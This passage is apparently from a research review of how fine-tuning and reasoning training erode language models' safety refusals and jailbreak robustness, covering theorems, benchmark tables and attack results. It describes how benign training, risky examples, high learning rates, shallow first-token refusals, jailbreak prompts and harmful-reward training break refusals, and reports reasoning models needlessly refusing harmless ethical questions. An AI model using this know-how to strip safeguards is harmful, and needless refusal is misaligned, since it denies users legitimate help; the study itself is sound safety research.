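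The value of β also matters. With β = 0.1, the best solution in the first example refuses only about 0.02% of the time. Cho and colleagues used far smaller values in training, 0.0001 for a 7B model and 0.001 for a 32B model. At those values, the KL penalty would do almost nothing to preserve refusals that earned less reward than complying. Real training may stop long before it reaches the best solution, so the theorem doesn't predict that refusals would collapse in practice.

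Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound on the change, based on another measure of how far the trained model has moved. In the example with β = 1, the bound is 0.51, while the actual change is 0.20. With a very small β, the bound rises to 2, which is uninformative because a share can't change by more than 1.

Their more hopeful result is that safety doesn't change if reward and safety are statistically independent. They suggest that developers can achieve this independence with a reward that is zero outside the target task. For example, a mathematics checker would give zero reward to any answer to a request for a weapon, so complying would score no higher than refusing.

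This argument has a gap because the proof finds the best solution for each prompt separately, as though the model had separate parameters for each one. In a real network, all prompts share parameters, so training on mathematics can interfere with refusals even if it never rewards an answer to a harmful request.

The KL penalty doesn't ensure that a model keeps its refusals, because training applies it only to the prompts in the training data. If those are all mathematics problems, the objective doesn't restrict how the model responds to harmful requests. A model that kept all its refusals and one that lost them all could get the same score. Nearly every answer to a mathematics problem is safe, so the theorem correctly predicts no loss of safety on those problems, where no one expected any.

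The theorem would cover harmful requests if a developer added them to the training prompts and gave every answer to them the same reward. The KL penalty would then favour the original refusals. Without such prompts, the theorem can't explain why safety would survive mathematics training, though Cho and colleagues' experiments found that safety changed little.

### Damage through shared parameters

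Other theories try to explain how harmless training could affect refusals. It isn't obvious why it would, because safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in a model's parameter space. A random update to a model with n parameters has only about d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. With billions of parameters, an unrelated update should therefore barely change the model along the directions that affect safety.

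Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out this way and still go wrong. A driver who sets off parallel to a cliff edge may still go over it if the road bends. If g is the gradient of the task loss, the change in the parameters after a short training time t is approximately:

−t · g + (t²/2) · (∇g)g

The first term is the initial direction, which may avoid the safety-sensitive directions entirely. The second term describes how the path bends, and it may bend into those directions. If so, movement along them grows as t², and the harm to safety grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling a short training run would then make the harm about 16 times as large.

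The theorem applies only near the starting point, and only if the path bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the bend because it required too much computation. They did confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and they measured how much the total update overlapped with them. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, the overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship.

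*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives some indirect support. In its experiments, training on harmless examples damaged safety to a similar degree whether the examples were chosen from the top of a gradient-based ranking, from the bottom, or at random. A simpler explanation would be that a few examples have gradients that conflict with safety, and such examples can cause harm, but harm can also occur without them.

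Springer and colleagues call the fragility of alignment an intrinsic property of gradient descent, but their proof assumes the model is trained on the task alone. Adding safety data would change the gradient and therefore the path training takes. They also accept that a defence might work if it kept updating its estimate of the sensitive directions during training.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, allows for both avoidable and unavoidable losses. The theory assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a direction in the model's internal activity. Training can shift that activity by a total distance of at most B. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is:

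safety gain = capability change · cos α + sin α · √(B² − capability change²)

At 90 degrees, the model can make its largest possible safety gain with no loss of capability. At 120 degrees, the largest safety gain reduces capability by half of B, but the model can get 87% of that gain while keeping capability constant. Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off. This seems to be a sign error, because the formula implies that a step towards safety at that angle would improve capability by the same amount.

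Young divides the overlap between safety and capability into two parts. The first exists because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, and it shrinks as the model gets wider, provided the number of capabilities doesn't grow just as fast. The second comes from the structure of the tasks and doesn't shrink. Young expects arithmetic and translation to have only the first kind of overlap, and persuasive writing and chemistry to have some of the second.

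These predictions are untested. Overlap doesn't prove that the goals conflict, since a model may need its knowledge of chemistry to recognise a dangerous request. The theory describes average behaviour near the starting model, and Young notes that it doesn't cover adversarial robustness, where the alignment tax is probably higher.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* derives a formula for an "unavoidable" loss in task performance when a developer limits the harm to alignment. The formula relies on an approximation for small parameter changes, so the loss is unavoidable only within that approximation. A different starting model or a larger change could avoid it.

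### Which theorems imply a real conflict

Only Tsipras and colleagues prove a conflict between objectives that no amount of data or better training could remove, and their proof is for an artificial task in which the attack can change the right answer. The equivalent for language models is a request whose harmful and harmless versions look the same.

The results of Chen and colleagues and of Cho and colleagues allow for objective conflict in a narrower set of cases, where the task and the safety goal require different answers to the same prompt. Unlike ordinary mathematics training, the two-path example creates this conflict, because it rewards the model for complying with a request that it should refuse.

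Springer and colleagues' theorem describes training interference, in which harmless training damages refusals because of the path it takes through the shared parameters. Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation is closer to under-investment, since more data reduces the loss. Young's theory allows for both objective conflict and interference, but only experiments can show how much of each there is.

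None of these theorems sets a minimum loss of jailbreak robustness for a language model that gets better at mathematics or coding, but they make different predictions about harmless training data. Chen and colleagues' bounds imply that a developer who mixes well-matched safety data into the harmless data should lose little robustness or capability if the two datasets share no prompts. Springer and colleagues' theorem implies that the same harmless data can weaken refusals when the model trains on it alone.

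## Experiments: fine-tuning on harmless data

Researchers saw training on harmless data weaken refusals before they had a theory to explain it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two chat models that refused almost all harmful requests and trained them further on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Companies do the same when they adapt a finished model to their own product.

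The two models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and Meta's open model Llama 2 7B Chat. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each run lasted one epoch, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

Qi and colleagues then sent each model 330 plainly worded harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

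| Model and training data | Harmful-response rate before (%) | After one epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The damage was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original safety data might have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining data might be the reason. If the safety data was less thorough, part of the loss would be due to under-investment in safety training.

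"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" suggests that safety declined overall either because the models forgot their safety training or because helpfulness and harmlessness are inherently in tension, but the experiment couldn't show which. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but 1,000 examples did no better.

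### What later studies added

Newer models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Llama models given extra safety training beforehand started at 0%, but the rate still rose to 85.7% for one trained on 256 safety examples, 59.6% for one trained on about 10,000 refusals, and 67.0% for one trained with DPO.

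However, the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Higher learning rates also did more harm in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025). The 100-example runs used a learning rate 2.5 times the one in Qi and colleagues' main Llama experiments. *When Safety Routing Breaks* trained Llama on the same number of examples with LoRA, and Llama's rate of harmful responses was 2.4%, lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, LoRA no longer protected Llama, whose rate reached 44.8%, but Qwen's was still only 9.1%.

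The effect on safety also depends on the choice of data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports experiments on models that take spoken input. Training Kimi-Audio on a random half of one harmless dataset lowered its harmful-response rate from 4.6% to 2.9%, while training on a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, and argues that the danger depends on whether training overturns a model's existing refusals.

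Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but the loss ranges from zero to about 86 percentage points. Some of the measured loss may come from judge errors or fade in later epochs, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer. When Llama 2 7B Chat received the 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

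To test how much the opening of an answer matters, Qi and colleagues forced the pretrained version of Llama 2, which had received no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for Google's pretrained Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has started to apologise usually goes on to refuse, because text usually continues that way. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect on plain requests by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

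The trained models seem to have taken the shortcut of changing mainly the first few tokens of their answers. Qi and colleagues found that, on harmful answers, the per-token KL divergence between the chat and pretrained versions was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

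If refusals depend on the opening, harmless fine-tuning could weaken them by making helpful openings more likely. Qi and colleagues tested this by limiting how far training could change the first five tokens. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of every token in the example answer. Their method multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight:

w = 2 · σ(β · log(original probability / new probability))

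The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5, so w starts at 1. As fine-tuning raises a token's probability above its original value, w shrinks. The setting β was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.02 if it is among the second to fifth tokens and 0.89 if it comes later.

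After training on dialogue summaries, Llama 2's harmful-response rate was 3.2% with this method and 23.4% with ordinary SFT. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues taught Llama 2 to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, and the model then lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Both results support the explanation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

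### Drift out of a safe region

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at a model's parameters throughout training instead of only at the beginning and end. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and gave another copy extra safety training. The change in the first copy's parameters defined a "danger direction", and the change in the second's defined a "safety direction". They checked that moving a model along the danger direction made it less safe, then measured how far harmless fine-tuning moved the model along each direction.

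Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model kept moving in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. At first it moved quickly, from 0 to about 6 on their scale, but its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. It then moved more slowly while the score dropped below 1. They conclude that the model starts in a safe region, where it can tolerate some drift, and that safety collapses once it leaves.

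Most of their other combinations of model and dataset followed the same two-stage pattern, although Llama 3.1 8B declined more evenly on Alpaca. More data also caused more drift. Qwen3-8B ended with a safety score of 3.8 when trained on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 when trained on 50,000.

Springer and colleagues' theorem describes movement towards sensitive directions that starts slowly and then accelerates. In this study, the movement was fastest at the start. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the two studies define their directions differently, but it suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data can move a model in an unsafe direction immediately, without its path first having to curve that way.

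The danger direction may also include changes that aren't dangerous. Wang and colleagues produced it with SFT on direct answers, and the harmless training was also SFT on direct answers, so some of the overlap could come from learning to answer directly. They produced the safety direction with DPO, so the comparison between the two directions isn't quite even.

### Harmless examples with harmful gradients

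Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety much more than others. Wang and colleagues scored each example's risk as how far one training step on it moves the model in the danger direction, minus how far it moves the model in the safety direction. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered from highest to lowest risk. The harmful-response rates, in the same order, were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%.

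Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked for the larger Qwen3-32B, where the riskiest set produced a rate of 28.9%, compared with 2.0% for the safest. These results are evidence against Springer and colleagues' claim that better data curation can't fix the fragility of alignment. At least in these runs, the choice of examples from a single harmless dataset determined most of the damage.

It is less clear that the damage requires gradients resembling harmful ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used two earlier methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients should conflict least with safety. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the two resulting sets still produced harmful-response rates of 52.7% and 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. For one version of Llama with extra safety training, the selected examples produced a higher rate than random ones, 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

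The earlier methods may rank examples badly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, these methods ordered the five sets correctly by damage in only one of 12 cases, while the new scores did so in 10. Wang and colleagues also trained differently, using LoRA for their main tests, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* updated all the parameters. Aggressive training may do damage with almost any examples, and gentler training mainly with the risky ones.

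### Recognising harm without refusing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and the logit lens estimates the score the model would give each possible next word if it stopped after a given layer. In the late layers of the safe model, the scores of words that begin a refusal overtook those of words that begin a helpful answer. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of the refusal words still rose, but those of the helpful words rose in earlier layers and ended higher.

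The study also measured how sensitive the model's behaviour was to small parameter changes. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive but answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. This could help explain why refusals are lost more easily than knowledge.

Another experiment copied the safe model's internal state after the last layer into the damaged model, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model only converts that state into word probabilities, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the answer.

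The damage was also easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. Forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered one model's rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The study takes this as a sign that the knowledge needed for refusing had survived. But Qi and colleagues got a similar improvement in 2024 from pretrained models without safety training, so the improvement from a forced apology can't show that the effects of safety training remain. The recovery from 10 examples is better evidence, though it would be more convincing with a test of how many examples a pretrained model needs to reach the same rate.

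Roh and colleagues found that fine-tuned audio models also still recognize harmful requests but fail to refuse them. They believe text models lose both abilities, but the logit-lens results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest that text models can still recognize harmful requests too.

These explanations all describe training interference, and they are compatible. For example, parameters could drift in a direction that mainly affects the last layers, which determine the first words of the model's answer.

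### Six training objectives under attack

The experiments so far mostly used plain requests. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak robustness with five simple prompt-based attacks, such as role-play. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, comparing six objectives under the same training settings. The table shows the attack success rate after mathematics training, averaged over all five attacks and every amount of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

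| Objective | How it trains the model | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reproduces example answers | 8.5 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | Favours the better answer in each pair | 9.1 ± 1.3 |
| ORPO | Combines SFT with a comparison of paired answers | 6.8 ± 1.0 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt | 9.5 ± 1.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks openly for bad behaviour in half the prompts, so that the model ties it to such requests | 10.1 ± 1.4 |
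| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Penalises moving away from the original model's outputs | 11.5 ± 1.6 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the amount of training made a large difference. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, all six objectives gave similar attack success rates. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the rates for SFT and DPO were rising fastest as the models got better at mathematics, and ORPO had the lowest rate. At 800,000 tokens, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy, about the same as SFT, with an attack success rate of 9.3%. ORPO had a slightly lower attack success rate of 8.7%, but its accuracy was 60.0%.

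SFT has the second-lowest average in the table and KL-regularised fine-tuning has the highest, which doesn't fit well with Vennemeyer and colleagues' description of SFT and DPO as consistently more vulnerable. The evidence against SFT therefore comes from the longer training runs. For the other three subjects, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The training data also differed. The data for DPO and ORPO included pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so ORPO's robustness may come partly from this safety data. The pairs can't be the whole explanation, because DPO used them too and still made models more vulnerable. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT component keeps the model anchored while the pairs teach it to avoid unsafe answers, but they didn't test this.

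The patterns were broadly similar in four other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. If the advantage of inoculation prompting holds up, the models could have improved at mathematics without the extra vulnerability that came from long SFT runs.

### Did the capability gain require the loss?

Some of the largest safety losses came with no measured gain in capability. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate to 75.4% and lowered its MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the harmful-response rate was 2.4% and the MMLU score was 68.2, so full fine-tuning was worse on both measures. It may still have improved instruction following, the skill Alpaca is meant to teach, which these tests didn't measure.

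Wang and colleagues' main results on risk scores show that low-risk examples do little damage, but they don't show whether a model learns as much from them as from higher-risk ones.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues measured both harmful responses and task performance when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of a response. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's harmful-response rate was 1.5% and Gemma's was 1.8%. The task scores in this table measure overlap with a reference answer for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

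| Model and task | Task score before | Task score: SFT / limited SFT | Harmful-response rate (%): SFT / limited SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 / 50.1 | 23.4 / 3.2 |
| Llama 2, database queries | 14.9 | 99.1 / 98.5 | 15.4 / 3.2 |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 25.5 | 41.7 / 37.4 | 3.3 / 2.0 |
| Gemma, summaries | 36.0 | 51.5 / 51.9 | 2.0 / 2.4 |
| Gemma, database queries | 88.0 | 99.2 / 98.6 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
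| Gemma, mathematics | 28.5 | 63.3 / 63.6 | 2.9 / 1.7 |

On database queries, ordinary SFT improved Llama 2's score by 84.2 points and raised its harmful-response rate by 13.9 points. The limited version improved the score by 83.6 points and raised the rate by only 1.7, so nearly all of the safety loss was avoidable. Gemma lost almost no safety even with ordinary SFT, although its mathematics score more than doubled. Llama 2's mathematics result looks more like a real trade-off, since the limited version lowered the harmful-response rate by 1.3 points compared with ordinary SFT but also lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Another method might avoid that loss of accuracy. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for instance, reports better task performance and fewer safety regressions from a method that limits how often fine-tuning makes a response less safe.

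The standard runs in these experiments had no safety examples in the fine-tuning data. They show that a model can lose its refusal behavior when nothing in its new training maintains it, but not that the capability gain required this loss. The table includes runs with the gain and without the loss.

However, those counterexamples concern plain requests, not jailbreaks. Protecting the first five tokens preserves the model's existing refusals, which still depend on those tokens. A jailbreak that gets the model past the opening words of its usual refusal could therefore work as well after the protected training as before.

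## Experiments: training models to reason

Fine-tuning on summaries or database queries teaches a model one narrow skill. Reasoning training changes a model much more and often makes it much better at mathematics and coding. If capability gains themselves weaken refusals, reasoning training should weaken them too.

Developers mainly use two methods to train models to reason. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates reasoning traces (the steps before an answer) that another model, usually a stronger one, has written. Researchers often call this distillation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own traces and earns a reward for correct answers.

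Two studies seem to disagree about how these methods affect safety. Cho and colleagues conclude that SFT damages it and RLVR preserves it, while Kini and colleagues report that every method they tested reduced it.

### The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves refusals

Cho and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. They gave each model 1,418 harmful requests from five benchmarks and used a classifier to label the answers. On average, SFT raised the harmful-response rate by 24.8 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by 3.2.

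The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table pools the five benchmarks and weights every request equally. "Pretrained" models had no instruction or safety training. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful-response rate (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, pretrained | RLVR, REINFORCE++ algorithm | 59.8 → 39.4 | – |
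| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, pretrained | RLVR, GRPO algorithm | 59.8 → 51.0 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | RLVR | 26.0 → 28.6 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5 → 15.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR | 14.5 → 16.9 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR | 9.8 → 13.8 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 → 25.0 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 → 44.1 | 81.6 → 91.6 |

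The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful requests before RLVR and so had little safety to lose. The rate of harmful answers rose in the other four runs. For the three models that started with safety training, it rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Most of the 32B model's increase came from the largest benchmark, where its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, a change that chance would not easily explain.

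RLVR probably does weaken refusals a little. Cho and colleagues found no sign that it made models less safe on average, but their average included the two Qwen2.5-Math runs. Still, among the three models that started from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, SFT did about four to nine times as much damage as RLVR.

However, SFT also improved the 32B model far more. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, RLVR raised the model's score from 13.3% to 16.7%, a gain of one problem, while the SFT versions scored 60.0% and 53.3%. RLVR may have preserved safety here because it hardly improved the model, which would be consistent with a trade-off.

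Other rows in the table are harder to explain that way. Starting from the same model, OpenThinker scored higher than s1.1 on mathematics and lost less than half as much safety. RLVR also raised the accuracy of two pretrained models by 14 and 17 points, while the harmful-response rate of the first rose by 2.6 points and that of the second fell by 8.8.

The test may also have made all the models look less safe than they are. Cho and colleagues began each model's answer with "Let's think step by step", the phrase they had used in training. This phrase takes up the opening of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found that refusals usually start. It mildly encourages the model to answer, and removing it changed the harmfulness scores, but it is much weaker than a real jailbreak.

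### The evidence that every method does damage

Kini and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six behaviours: refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic language, avoiding stereotypes, judging right and wrong, protecting private information, and handling questions about events after their training data ends. In their summary chart, reasoning models do worse on all six.

But the chart combines results from different training methods. The fall in refusals from 80% to 20% comes from comparing ordinary chat models with distilled ones. The stereotyping result comes from models trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four come from models trained with SFT. So the chart doesn't show that any one method damaged all six behaviours. It also doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues on refusals, because Kini and colleagues give no refusal score for reinforcement learning.

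Kini and colleagues' other results for reinforcement learning are mostly unfavourable. The average toxicity score rose from 17.7 to 31.4, and from 13.5 to 20.9 when the instructions forbade toxic language. The share of stereotyped answers to neutral prompts rose from 4.9% to 14.4%. Accuracy on ethical questions fell from 59.1% to 53.3%, while refusals to answer those harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 15.8%. Results with several jailbreak instructions were mixed. A general jailbreak, which told models to ignore content policies and be rude, raised the share of stereotyped answers to 11.2%, compared with 1.8% for the chat models. But when the instructions told models to ignore human morality when judging an action, accuracy was almost the same (69.9% compared with 70.4%).

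Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for most of these losses. One model in this group, DeepScaleR, is a distilled model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) that was trained further with reinforcement learning. Kini and colleagues also tested the distilled model, so their results allow a comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning.

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Distilled | Distilled, then RL (DeepScaleR) | SFT (s1.1 1.5B) |
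|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 40.4 |
| Toxicity, when told to avoid it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 41.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 6.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Refusals of harmless ethical questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 | 100.0 |
| MATH500 accuracy | 49.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 42.4 |
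| AIME 2024 accuracy | 6.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of the deterioration was already present after distillation. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score from 16.7% to 43.3%, while toxicity changed by less than one point and needless refusals fell slightly. Stereotyping rose by four points on neutral prompts and fell by two under the jailbreak. DeepScaleR accounts for the whole average increase in stereotyping on neutral prompts, since the other two models in that comparison gave stereotyped answers at most 0.2% of the time. Under the general jailbreak, however, those two models' rates were also 5 to 6 points higher than those of the matching chat models.

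The SFT model in the last column got worse at mathematics and also had the highest toxicity. It scored zero on AIME and never gave a usable verdict on an ethical question, so it may have lost the ability to answer in the expected form. Its 100% refusal rate therefore probably doesn't mean that it became cautious.

DeepScaleR's history doesn't explain all the toxicity results. Two Qwen3 4B reasoning models, which Kini and colleagues also class as trained with reinforcement learning, scored about 35 for toxicity, compared with 8.6 for the 4B chat model. The reasoning models didn't start from that chat model, which is a separate release, so other differences in training could account for some of the gap.

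Read this way, the two studies mostly agree. Both found large losses in the s1.1 models, which learned by imitation. The drop in refusal score to 20% also followed imitation training. Reinforcement learning had a small effect where the results can be compared with a known starting model.

### Why imitation may do more damage

A math problem usually has many correct answers that differ in wording, length and method. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and makes the successful ones more likely. SFT trains the model to imitate the teacher's answers, even those the model would almost never have written.

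Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 20% of the time, correctly in style B 5% of the time, and otherwise incorrectly. If training keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, the model ends up using style A 80% of the time and style B 20%. Its KL divergence from the original model is then log 4, or about 1.4. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher who always uses style B, the divergence is log 20, or about 3.0. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the second diverges about twice as much from the original. If the teacher always gave an answer that the original model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing, the divergence would be about 13.8.

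Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove under simplifying assumptions that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the always-correct solution closest to the starting model in KL divergence. They also tested the idea by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and SFT. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks of other skills, including general knowledge and coding. Those scores stayed nearly the same as the model improved at its new task with reinforcement learning, but fell with SFT, most sharply after mathematics training.

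To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes it lost. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

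The most informative experiments changed the SFT data. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels for the digit task that kept the KL divergence as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model learns from, and SFT can avoid it if those answers are well chosen.

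None of the six benchmarks measured refusals, so this work alone doesn't show that the explanation applies to safety. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) provide a closer test. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then measured performance on the other tasks, including two safety datasets, one of them WildJailbreak. RLVR improved performance on the target task without a noticeable drop elsewhere. The models trained with SFT either forgot much more or, at a lower learning rate, learned the target task less well.

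This comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is some of the best evidence on reasoning and safety at similar levels of capability, because reinforcement learning matched or beat SFT on most of the target tasks. But the reported drop is an average across mathematics, knowledge, safety and other tasks, so stable scores on the other tasks could hide a modest loss of refusals.

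*Retaining by Doing* also tested which part of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. The benefit came from on-policy data, meaning answers the model writes during training. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty. The small changes that Cho and colleagues observed are therefore probably due more to on-policy data than to the KL penalty in their drift theorem.

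A simple simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests why. It represents old knowledge and a new skill as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. If the model can adjust the peaks separately, reinforcement learning can move the new peak into place and leave the old one almost untouched, while SFT takes probability away from the old peak to cover the new target. If the model has only one peak, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than SFT. The advantage of reinforcement learning thus depends on the model being able to change how it solves problems without changing how it responds to other requests.

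Measurements by Kini and colleagues partly fit this explanation. On harmless ethical questions, the KL divergence from the 1.5B chat model was 410 for s1.1, the SFT model, 27 for the distilled model and 19 for DeepScaleR. On toxicity prompts, the divergence was large for all three, at 474, 357 and 346. Small differences in each word add up over long reasoning traces. The distilled model also learned by imitation but stayed much closer to the chat model than s1.1 did on the ethical questions, so imitation doesn't always cause the same amount of drift. Kini and colleagues describe this analysis as diagnostic and don't claim that the drift caused the losses.

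*Bait* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward that favours harmful answers destroys safety more thoroughly than SFT on harmful examples, and leaves the model's capabilities intact.

### Refusals that the model can still produce

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that a reasoning model that answers a harmful request still has the ability to refuse but does not use it.

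Li and colleagues first added safety reminders or examples of refusals to the prompts of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. With examples of refusals, the harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench fell from 33% to 17% for the 8B model and from 45% to 23% for the 7B model. (Despite the benchmark's name, the paper describes no attack added to the harmful requests in the main tests.) Accuracy on school mathematics also fell by 11 points in both models. They suspected that reasoning and refusing were competing inside the model, and that the stronger reasoning response masked the refusals.

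To test this, they removed the parts of each network that seemed to matter for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each connection as:

importance = size of the weight × strength of the signals reaching it

They calculated the scores once on reasoning problems and once on a safety dataset. They then removed the parts of the network that scored in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. This made the models much safer, while removing a random 20% of the network had almost no effect on safety.

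A network with many important parts missing might be safer only because it can no longer write a useful answer. The random removal only partly checks for this, because it mostly removes parts that matter less. Neither of the experiment's two benchmarks was a fully independent test, since Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench results to choose how much to remove and built their safety dataset from AdvBench.

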